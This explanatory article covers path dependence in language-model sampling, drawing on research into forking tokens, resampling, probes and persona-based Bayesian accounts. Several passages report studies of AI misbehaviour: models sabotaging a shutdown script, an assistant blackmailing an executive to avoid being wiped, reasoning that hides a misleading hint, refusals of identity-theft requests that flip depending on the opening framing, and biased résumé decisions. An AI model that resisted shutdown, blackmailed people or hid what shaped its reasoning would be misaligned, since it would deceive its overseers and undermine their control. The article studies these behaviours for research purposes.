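# Path dependence in sampled outputs and the consistency of model values

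## How can one model give opposite answers to the same question?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it forms the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If two people ask the same model the same question, one may get a case for a proposal and the other a case against it, and each case may be internally consistent. This happens because the model writes a response in small pieces, choosing each partly by chance, and the pieces already written change the odds for the next one. Path dependence is the effect of those earlier pieces on which later text, and which final answer, becomes likely. People take moral and practical advice from these systems, and companies let them act with little supervision, so it matters whether the answers express anything stable.

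### How a model writes a response

A language model writes a response one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network scores every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats with the longer text. Sampling means that the decoder picks at random according to the probabilities, so it picks a token with probability 0.2 one time in five on average. A sample is one complete response produced this way, and the prefix is the part of the response generated so far.

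The network's calculation need not involve chance. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the same input gives the same scores under controlled conditions, and that randomness enters when the decoder draws a token. Even the draw is repeatable in principle, because a computer's random numbers come from an algorithm that anyone can restart from the same seed. Fixing the seed makes one path repeat but doesn't change the probabilities of the other paths.

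Temperature is a setting, written $T$, that controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support system that is about to take one of four actions, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. For simplicity they treat each action as a single token.

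| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1, the system looks up the order in about 64% of runs. As the temperature falls towards zero, the decoder gets closer to always choosing the top token, and most software that accepts a temperature of exactly zero always chooses it.

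Users of many current models cannot always turn down the randomness that makes samples differ. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if it sets the temperature, or either of two related settings that remove unlikely tokens before one is sampled. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists OpenAI's reasoning models as generally accepting none of these settings, though it is a weaker source than a developer's own notes.

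The probability of a whole response follows from the chain rule. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Path dependence arises because each factor is conditioned on the earlier tokens as well as on $x$, so an early token can affect later ones. The effect can be very large. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes down the current year before naming the British head of state. It will answer Queen Elizabeth if it has written 2021 and King Charles if it has written 2024. By the time the model reaches the name, hardly any uncertainty remains, and someone who looked only at the probabilities of the last few tokens would conclude that the answer had been nearly certain from the start.

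Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before the final answer. Within any one response, this reasoning often determines the answer. But the reasoning is also sampled token by token, so it can vary by chance between responses, and because it adds a longer sequence of tokens, there are more points where it can vary.

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and web pages. In post-training, its developer adjusts it to reply to users as a helpful assistant would. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network that can continue novels and forum threads has learned to imitate many characters, or personas, each with its own traits and values. On their account, post-training picks out and refines one persona, which they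 call the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to ascribe values to the network, but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as a reader does to a character in a story. They are unsure how complete this account is.

### An answer of five sentences

Suppose someone asks whether a city should close its centre to cars, and a model replies in five sentences, each of them clearly for or clearly against. The first sentence is in favour with probability 0.6. Each of the four later sentences agrees with the first with probability 0.95. All four agree with probability $0.95^4 \approx 0.815$, which gives

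$$P(\text{wholly in favour}) = 0.6 \times 0.815 \approx 0.49$$

$$P(\text{wholly against}) = 0.4 \times 0.815 \approx 0.33$$

and leaves about 19% of answers mixed. Now suppose instead that every sentence is a separate draw, in favour with probability 0.6 whatever came before.

| | Wholly in favour | Wholly against | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later sentences tend to follow the first | 49% | 33% | 19% |
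| Every sentence is a separate draw | 8% | 1% | 91% |

(The top row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Across thousands of answers, the share of sentences in favour is almost the same in the two cases, at 59% in one and 60% in the other. The cases differ in how those sentences are grouped into answers. With separate draws, most answers visibly contradict themselves. With path dependence, most answers are consistent, but here the tendency that makes each answer consistent also makes different answers contradict each other. Two answers would be flatly opposed about 32% of the time, compared with roughly one time in 600 under separate draws. Readers would see this contradiction only by comparing answers, so the coherence of a single answer is poor evidence about what the next sample will contain.

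The outcome distribution is the set of probabilities of the possible final answers, given a prompt and any prefix. In the example, it starts at 49, 33 and 19%. After a favourable first sentence, it becomes 81% wholly in favour, 19% mixed and 0% wholly against. In real text, the turn can come later, at what Bigelow and colleagues call a forking token, where substituting another likely token greatly changes the outcome distribution.

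Lowering the temperature can make opposite answers more common. If temperature acted on whole sentences as it does on tokens, a setting of 0.5 would raise the 0.6 to about 0.69 and the 0.95 to about 0.997. Then 68% of answers would be wholly in favour, 30% wholly against and 1% mixed. Two readers would get opposite answers about 42% of the time, more often than before, because the setting removes mixed answers faster than it removes the minority view. Close to zero, the minority view does disappear, and the model would look unanimous although only the sampling rule has changed.

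The 0.6 is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and current models are much more consistent on plain questions. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 short, clear questions, twenty times each. Depending on the model, all twenty answers took the same position on 71 to 94% of the questions.

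### Four sources of variation

A model's answers can differ because of sampling, the wording of the prompt, the course of the conversation or the computing hardware. An experiment on one of these has to hold the others constant or measure them separately.

A model can give opposite answers to the same prompt under the same settings because each response is sampled separately. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 twenty times who it was, it took the same position every time, but the answers from a copy further trained on insecure computer code split into five incompatible identities. They call two responses incompatible if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both, which is a stricter standard than the responses being different. They also point out that even a perfectly coherent agent might give conflicting answers for two reasons. The question may be ambiguous, so that different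 samples settle on different readings. In one experiment, for example, models sabotaged a script that was meant to shut them down, apparently to finish their task, but the resistance largely vanished once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority. The agent may also have no preference but be required to name an option.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer more often than chance alone does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) separate the two effects most clearly, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had four models assign blame in 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Before changing the wording, they ran each dilemma three times. The three verdicts failed to match in about 4% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1 and 13% for DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four. Small edits, such as changing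 an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range that reruns produce anyway. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, which is hard to explain by chance.

Changes to the instructions mattered about as much. On the original stories, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to explain themselves before rather than after giving the verdict. This alters the prefix as well as the prompt, because the verdict now follows a paragraph of explanation and depends on it. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones look steadier under simple rephrasing. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families gave the same verdict to both paraphrases in at least nine of ten pairs, although with so few pairs, one changed verdict moves the score by ten percentage points.

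The order of the options can also affect the answer when the response is a single token, with no earlier sampled tokens to influence it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two situations was morally worse and allowed only a number as the reply. It presented every pair in both orders so that a model's preference for one position would not be mistaken for a moral judgement. People's moral judgements also shift with order and phrasing.

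Path dependence can extend across a whole conversation because earlier turns normally remain in the model's input. If the model happened to argue against closing the city centre to cars, that argument is part of the input when the user later asks about parking charges. Two users who start with identical prompts soon have different inputs, partly because they write different messages and partly because the model's sampled replies differ by chance. Over many turns, the output may also move away from the model's usual persona, which researchers call persona drift. A change of position late in a conversation can therefore come from the user's messages, earlier sampled replies or the sampling of the latest reply, and the transcript alone seldom shows which.

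On ordinary servers, a model often gives different texts for identical prompts even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers slightly affects the total. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a thousand runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, on a large Qwen model, produced 80 different texts. All thousand agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. After the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all thousand runs were identical.

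In this case, path dependence starts from very small random differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the top token's probability typically varies by a few thousandths in BF16, a common low-precision number format, and by less than one thousandth in the more precise FP16. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is considerable for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. Hardware can therefore change the answer when the model is already divided, but it is unlikely to explain why a model would abandon a position it takes 99 times in 100. The Feynman example also shows only two ways of writing his birthplace, not a disagreement about values.

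### What a value could be in such a system

A working definition of a value, for these systems, is a tendency to favour one consideration over another across many choices, so a single response cannot show that a model has one. The definition implies nothing about inner experience. One answer against closing the city centre does not establish that the model puts shopkeepers' trade above clean air. Even a thousand answers to that prompt would not, because the wording might be responsible. Establishing it requires sampling the model more than once on each of many different choices in which trade and clean air compete.

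Even then, the split has more than one possible explanation. A single mild preference for closing the centre, blurred by noise, could produce the 49% and 33% in the example. In that case, the model holds one value weakly. Two personas with firm and opposite views could also produce those figures, if the first sentence brings out one of them 60% of the time. It would then be hard to name any value that belongs to the model as a whole rather than to one of its personas. Which explanation fits real models, and whether either allows stable values in a system that samples, are empirical as well as philosophical questions.

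## At what point in a response is the outcome decided?

Researchers use resampling to find when in a response the other answers became unlikely, which the finished text alone does not show. They keep the response up to some point, draw many new continuations from there, and count how the continuations end. If 95 of 100 end as the original did, the outcome was nearly fixed by that point, whereas an even split means it was still open. Repeating this at successive points shows how the distribution of outcomes changes over the whole response.

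### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues resample at every token, in a procedure they call Forking Paths Analysis. It begins with a base path, a single response in which the decoder takes the likeliest token at each step. At every position, the researchers list up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. They append each one to the text so far and sample 30 continuations, and a second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation. The outcome distribution at position $t$ is

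$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x^*_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

where $x^*_{<t}$ is the base path before that position, $w$ is a candidate token, and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers among continuations that start with $w$. If two likely tokens have very different $o_{t,w}$, the response forks there.

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate of the outcome distribution, so the plotted estimate fluctuates even when the true distribution stays the same. To separate real jumps from this noise, the researchers compute the distance between each $o_t$ and the starting distribution $o_0$, and fit straight segments to the resulting curve. They report a change point only if a curve with at least one break is more than nine times as probable, given the data, as a curve with none.

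Their clearest case comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. One question required the model to first identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to token 34, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34, where the base path named the actress, the most likely token was "Mia", and the distribution of final answers collapsed onto Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Putting "Robin" there instead led to a completely different distribution. Confidence in the answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last.

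In this example, the decoder chose the most likely token at every step but did not produce the most likely answer. So a response at temperature zero can be a poor guide to the answer the model would produce most often.

The model was GPT-3.5, from 2023, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. Using about 30 questions per task, Bigelow and colleagues found at least one change point in 43% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, 27% of school maths problems, 63% of puzzles about joining the last letters of names, and none of the puzzles about coin flips. Some of the forks were at tokens that look trivial, such as an opening bracket. They also estimated how likely a response was to finish without sampling a token that would greatly shift the outcome distribution. The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. A shift counted as large if it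 was roughly equivalent to a fall from certainty to 58% on a two-way question, so many of the diverted responses could still have ended in the same answer.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and 200 continuations per candidate, rising to 1,000 on two of the questions. Most of the fluctuation disappeared. Separate batches of continuations differed by almost exactly as much as expected by chance, and the error shrank with the square root of the number of continuations. A few sharp jumps remained, separated by long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly. So the forks are real, but a plot based on 30 continuations makes a response look more erratic than it is.

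Smaller demonstrations also show that forks can occur at unremarkable tokens. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct going wrong on three maths problems at a comma, a full stop and the word "The". It reports that in each case the text that followed left out a quantity the solution needed, although the model had ranked a better token second or third. Searching for forks by looking for tokens about which the model is unsure takes little compute but is unreliable. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that the options at such tokens are frequently near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's", which lead to the same outcome.

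All these models are small by current standards. The full method also needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens, which are not always available for commercial models. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) measures a fork by how much the typical continuation changes at each step. It had to do this without token probabilities because Anthropic's API does not provide them.

There is also a mathematical limit on how much forks can matter. The outcome distribution before a token is the average of the distributions after each possible token, weighted by that token's probability. In the city-centre example, the first sentence had a 60% chance of being favourable, and the answer then had an 81% chance of being wholly favourable. An unfavourable first sentence left no chance of that, so the overall chance was 60% of 81%, or about 49%. If 99% of a model's samples give the same answer, at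 most 2% can reach a point where the other answer has even odds, because about half of those would go on to give it. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that language models are often a single token away from a very different answer. That can be true in a large share of samples only where the model's answers already vary from sample to sample.

### Which sentences lead to blackmail?

Chains of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so resampling at every token takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled at each sentence instead. They studied a decision with moral weight, using a scenario adapted from a test that Anthropic had published. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns from the inbox that the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it in seven minutes, at five o'clock, and that he is having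 an affair. In some responses, Alex threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

The researchers ran four open reasoning models (two from Qwen, one from DeepSeek and a Llama-based Nemotron model). For each model, they generated 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or expressing a wish to survive.

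The basic measure of a sentence's importance compares the outcomes when the sentence $S_i$ stays with the outcomes when the model writes something different, $T_i$, in its place:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the outcome with the original sentence and $A'$ is the outcome without it. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The symbol $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers judged this with a numerical measure of sentence similarity.

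By this measure all kinds of sentence looked about equally important, and the reason turned out to be repetition. If the model doesn't write "Kyle is vulnerable because of the affair" in one place, it may well write it three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, the number of times they had to resample before an idea stayed out of the text. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back:

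$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). For a choice with a 50% probability, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Planning sentences mattered more, especially those that first proposed writing to Kyle about the affair.

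The experiment can't rule out survival as a motive for the blackmail. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the situation means for Alex's ability to keep pursuing its goals, and that instruction was still there after the researchers removed the sentence. A motive could also affect the network's calculations without appearing in the text, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge. Every base chain ended in blackmail, so the experiment shows what sustains or diverts such a chain but doesn't measure how often a model would start one.

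A low score may also mean only that the model can redo a step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and gets the right answer when resampled from any step. The model may need to write out some working, but no particular sentence is necessary.

Macar and colleagues also tried to steer the models away from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different chain. All three kinds had effects clustered near zero. The researchers then resampled at the same place until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

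Foreign sentences and the model's own sentences differed less in their immediate effects than in their effects on the final outcome. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored the insertion in about a quarter of cases with foreign sentences and 11% with its own. It changed its plan in 62 to 65% of cases with foreign sentences and 67% with its own. Foreign sentences often redirected the next few lines, but the reasoning then tended to return to its earlier course. So if an experimenter edits a chain of thought by hand and the answer doesn't change, they can't infer that the reasoning was irrelevant.

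### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Refusing harmful requests is one of the most heavily trained choices a chatbot makes, so the prompt alone might determine whether a model refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using four open reasoning models and 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They sampled five chains of thought for each request and five final responses for each chain, then scored each response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the prompt alone determined the outcome, responses to the same request would vary no more across chains than within one.

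Holding the reasoning chain fixed substantially reduced the variation in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the outcome was practically certain once the reasoning was complete. The models also refused many requests every time, regardless of the reasoning.

For two of the models, the researchers then resampled sentence by sentence on 32 requests per model where different chains had led to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became clear gradually. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, it was often clear after one sentence. On a request about identity theft, chains that began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" had an average compliance score of 0.98, while those that began "someone is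 asking me how to commit identity theft" averaged 0.00. The two openings state nearly the same facts, but the first presents the crime as a problem to solve and the second presents it as somebody else's request.

The same openings had broadly similar effects on another model that learned from DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation may acquire the form of deliberation without its function, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules and rewarded it for the result. But the two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The requests were selected because the models were divided on them, so the results don't measure how common such divisions are.

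### Can the outcome be fixed before the first token?

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict something from them. If a probe can predict the final answer from the activations before the model writes any reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer the model already had.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built such probes for five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google:

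| Question | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 87% | 88% | 0.999 |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 90% | 89% | 0.996 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 78% | 89% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 65% | 90% | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict on tasks where reasoning added least. For questions about acceptable behaviour, which come closest to value judgements, the predictions had an AUC of at least 0.99 in all five models. For logical deduction, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, presumably because the models worked out much of the answer as they wrote.

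Under controlled conditions, the activations at the end of a prompt are the same for every sample of that prompt, because the decoder hasn't drawn any tokens yet. A probe at that point can't distinguish the samples that will end in yes from those that will end in no. If a model answers yes in half of its samples, the most the probe could recover is that 50% figure. The high AUCs therefore come from differences between prompts, and they suggest that the models were seldom evenly divided on these questions. The same applies to *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), which predicted, before the first token of a chain of thought, whether it would succeed. It used temperature zero, where each question normally has only one path.

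A predictable answer can also change later. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. When they instead replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, although the probes had predicted these answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98.

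Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model calls an external tool, such as a weather service. In two small reasoning models, probes predicted the choice before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9. The predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect by the end. The prediction before the reasoning matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the decision in the remaining cases.

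To find out whether the early signal affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from calling a tool, a technique known as steering. This reversed between 7 and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. The written reasoning usually justified the new decision. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, an unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model set the volume to 100 and gave reasons for doing so. Because the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, the experiment shows that this direction in the activations influences the choice, but not that the choice was final before the reasoning began.

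In larger models, too, how early the answer can be predicted depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. It used probes to predict each model's final answer, and also cut the reasoning off at various points and made the model answer immediately. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, both methods recovered the final answer with high accuracy from the start, well before a reader could have predicted it from the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved gradually. Within the DeepSeek family, the largest model's MMLU answers were predictable earlier than those of the smaller models.

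In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) connect this work to resampling by combining Forking Paths Analysis with steering. They found that the model was easier to steer at tokens where the outcome was more uncertain.

### Sudden forks and gradual accumulation

Some studies find that a model settles on an answer suddenly and others that it does so gradually, but they do not all measure the same thing. Making the model answer immediately shows what it would say if it stopped reasoning at that point, while resampling the rest of the response shows what it would probably say if it continued. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines the commitment as the probability that an immediate answer would be correct, and the verdict as the probability that the eventual answer will be correct.

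Resampling the rest of a response and forcing an immediate answer can give completely different results about when the outcome is decided. Suppose a model always gets a certain long multiplication right if it writes out the working. Resampling from any token would give the right answer 100% of the time, but an answer forced before the working was done would be a guess.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined three recent open models on maths, logic and science problems. In most chains of thought, a single sentence took the model from having no clear guess to its final answer. This is good evidence that, on such problems, the answer a model would give if made to answer immediately changes suddenly. It isn't evidence that most chains could have gone another way at that sentence, because the sentence may have completed a calculation that the model would have finished anyway.

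Agents, models that act over many steps, seem to settle on decisions less directly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) made agents choose an action immediately at 98,310 points in their reasoning, across 1,276 decisions. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning explicitly stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also distinguishes the point where a preference stabilises from the point where the answer appears in the text.

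A settling point of this kind can be identified only in hindsight, and it need not correspond to any event. If two teams start level and a fair coin decides who scores each point, the median time of their last tie is about halfway through the match, and changes of lead become several times rarer towards the end, although no particular toss decides the result. The agents' changes of preference also became rarer, falling from 13% per measured point in the first tenth of the reasoning to 2% in the last. These figures are consistent with either many small influences or a moment of decision.

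Macar and colleagues observed this kind of accumulation more directly. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the chain, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 answers each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence accounting for the rise. The hint had affected many small choices, including whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

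Effects spread over many sentences are hard to find by changing one sentence at a time. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted or replaced individual steps and left the rest of the chain in place. The vast majority of these changes had no meaningful effect, perhaps because the remaining steps carried enough of the same information.

Macar and colleagues' study of job applications shows how small influences can add up when a model judges a person. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight on which the answers varied. On these eight, the model offered an interview in 46% of runs on average. Because the prompts were chosen for their varied answers, this figure doesn't measure the model's consistency on résumés in general. The researchers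 then generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings to measure how much each group changed the chance of an interview.

The versions of each résumé differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified strongly favoured rejection, and remarks about strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often did too. Chains of thought about Black women and white men contained somewhat different mixes of sentences, and on average these differences statistically accounted for about 78% of the gap in decisions between the two groups. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because earlier sentences had already made rejection nearly certain.

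## Why does an early choice shape what comes after it?

The words already written are evidence about who is writing, and a good text predictor uses that evidence to predict the next word. A letter that opens with "Dearest", for example, is less likely to be a complaint about a parking fine. A language model uses text it has just sampled in the same way. On the Bayesian account of path dependence, the response so far is evidence about which persona is writing, and the probabilities of the next token depend on that evidence. Some of the evidence is there only by chance, because the decoder could have drawn a different word.

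### Two personas and one word

Suppose that the writer is either the usual Assistant, A, or a cynical persona, B, and that B starts with a probability of 0.10. At the next position, a certain word has probability 0.40 if B is writing and 0.02 if A is writing. The overall probability of the word is

$$0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 0.058$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability of B after each possible draw:

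$$P(B \mid \text{word}) = \frac{0.040}{0.058} \approx 0.69 \qquad P(B \mid \text{another word}) = \frac{0.060}{0.942} \approx 0.064$$

A draw that happens about one time in 17 makes the cynical persona more likely than the Assistant. The rest of the time, the cynical persona becomes slightly less likely than before. Weighted by how often each result happens, its probability averages exactly 0.10.

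The average stays the same whatever the numbers are, because the probability of each word $w$ cancels:

$$\sum_w p(w)\,P(B \mid w) = \sum_w p(w)\,\frac{P(B)\,p(w \mid B)}{p(w)} = P(B)\sum_w p(w \mid B) = P(B)$$

The probability of B is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its present value, but it can still move a long way in any one response. If the model faces ten such choices in a row, with the same probabilities each time, B's probability ends up below 3% or above 96% in about 97% of responses, while the average over all responses stays at 10%. If the personas keep differing, about a tenth of responses end up as B's and the rest as A's, as if the predictor had picked a persona at random before the first word and kept to it.

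Even an ideal predictor would therefore have to show path dependence, because a response that switched persona at every sentence would not resemble anything either persona writes.

This result holds only at a temperature of 1. In the first sum above, $p(w)$ is how often the decoder draws the word, and in the denominator it is the probability that Bayes' rule requires. The two cancel only if they are equal. If we treat all the other words as a single alternative and lower the temperature to 0.5, the decoder draws B's word 0.4% of the time instead of 5.8%, and B's average probability falls from 0.10 to 0.066. At a temperature of 2, the decoder draws the word 20% of the time and the average rises to 0.19. At zero, it never draws the word, so B's probability falls in every response. The result also fails, for the same reason, if unlikely tokens are cut off before the draw. In this example a low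 temperature favours the persona that was already likelier, but in general it favours whichever persona goes with the likelier tokens.

The averaging rule for outcome distributions is a weaker claim than the one about personas. It follows arithmetically from the probabilities of what the model will do, so it holds at any temperature, as long as the same temperature applies to the rest of the response. The claim about personas could be false of a real network, because the network might give the evidence too much or too little weight.

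### Do real models weigh the evidence this way?

Roughly, in some experiments. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 yes-or-no exchanges in which the assistant answered as, say, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. They also steered its activations towards or away from the persona. Their formula for the log-odds of an in-character answer after $N$ examples is

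$$\log \frac{P(\text{in character})}{P(\text{not})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the persona's prior odds and $m$ is the strength of the steering, which works like a change in the prior. The last term is the evidence from the examples. If $\alpha$ were 0, every example would count equally, as independent pieces of evidence do for an ideal reasoner. In practice, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. As examples were added, behaviour changed little at first, then switched over a fairly short range, then levelled off. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

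The fit is impressive, but an S-shaped curve with four adjustable numbers can match many processes unrelated to Bayes' rule. The researchers also wrote the examples into the prompt, whereas path dependence concerns text the model has sampled.

In an experiment from *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described its thoughts about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The researchers then removed the role-play instruction and measured the surprisal of each token in the same text, meaning how improbable the model found it. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as with the instruction. By token 80 the gap had narrowed considerably, apparently because the opening of the answer gave the model much of the information that the instruction had provided. A model that merely picked up the passage's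 vocabulary might show a similar pattern, and the paper calls the Bayesian interpretation speculative.

The model's activations change as well. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) built up a prompt from first-person statements by one of three personas and expressed the model's internal state as a weighted mixture of three vectors, one per persona. By the end of the prompt, the correct persona's vector had an average weight of 0.96. The prior probability the model gave each persona is unknown, so the experiment can't show whether the state moved by the right amount.

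Direct tests of the martingale property have given evidence against the strict version of the account. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested models by giving them a series of observations from a simple random source and having them generate more. Generated observations contain no new information about the source, so the model's predictions should stay the same on average. They did over short continuations but drifted over longer ones in some settings, and the paper concluded that models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not doing Bayesian inference. Those models are old and the data were not prose, but the drift shows that a model's own output can shift its predictions in a consistent direction.

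He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for the same failure in ordinary reasoning. A second language model read each chain of thought and scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supported a claim at each step. The researchers then regressed the change in this belief $b$ on its earlier value:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

If reasoning followed the martingale rule, the slope $\beta_1$ would be zero, since nobody could predict the direction of a change from the starting point. A positive slope means that initial leanings tend to grow stronger. With a slope of 0.10, the gap between two chains that start 0.50 apart grows by 0.05 on average at the next step. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on questions, many about values, from a Reddit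 forum where people invite others to change their minds. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

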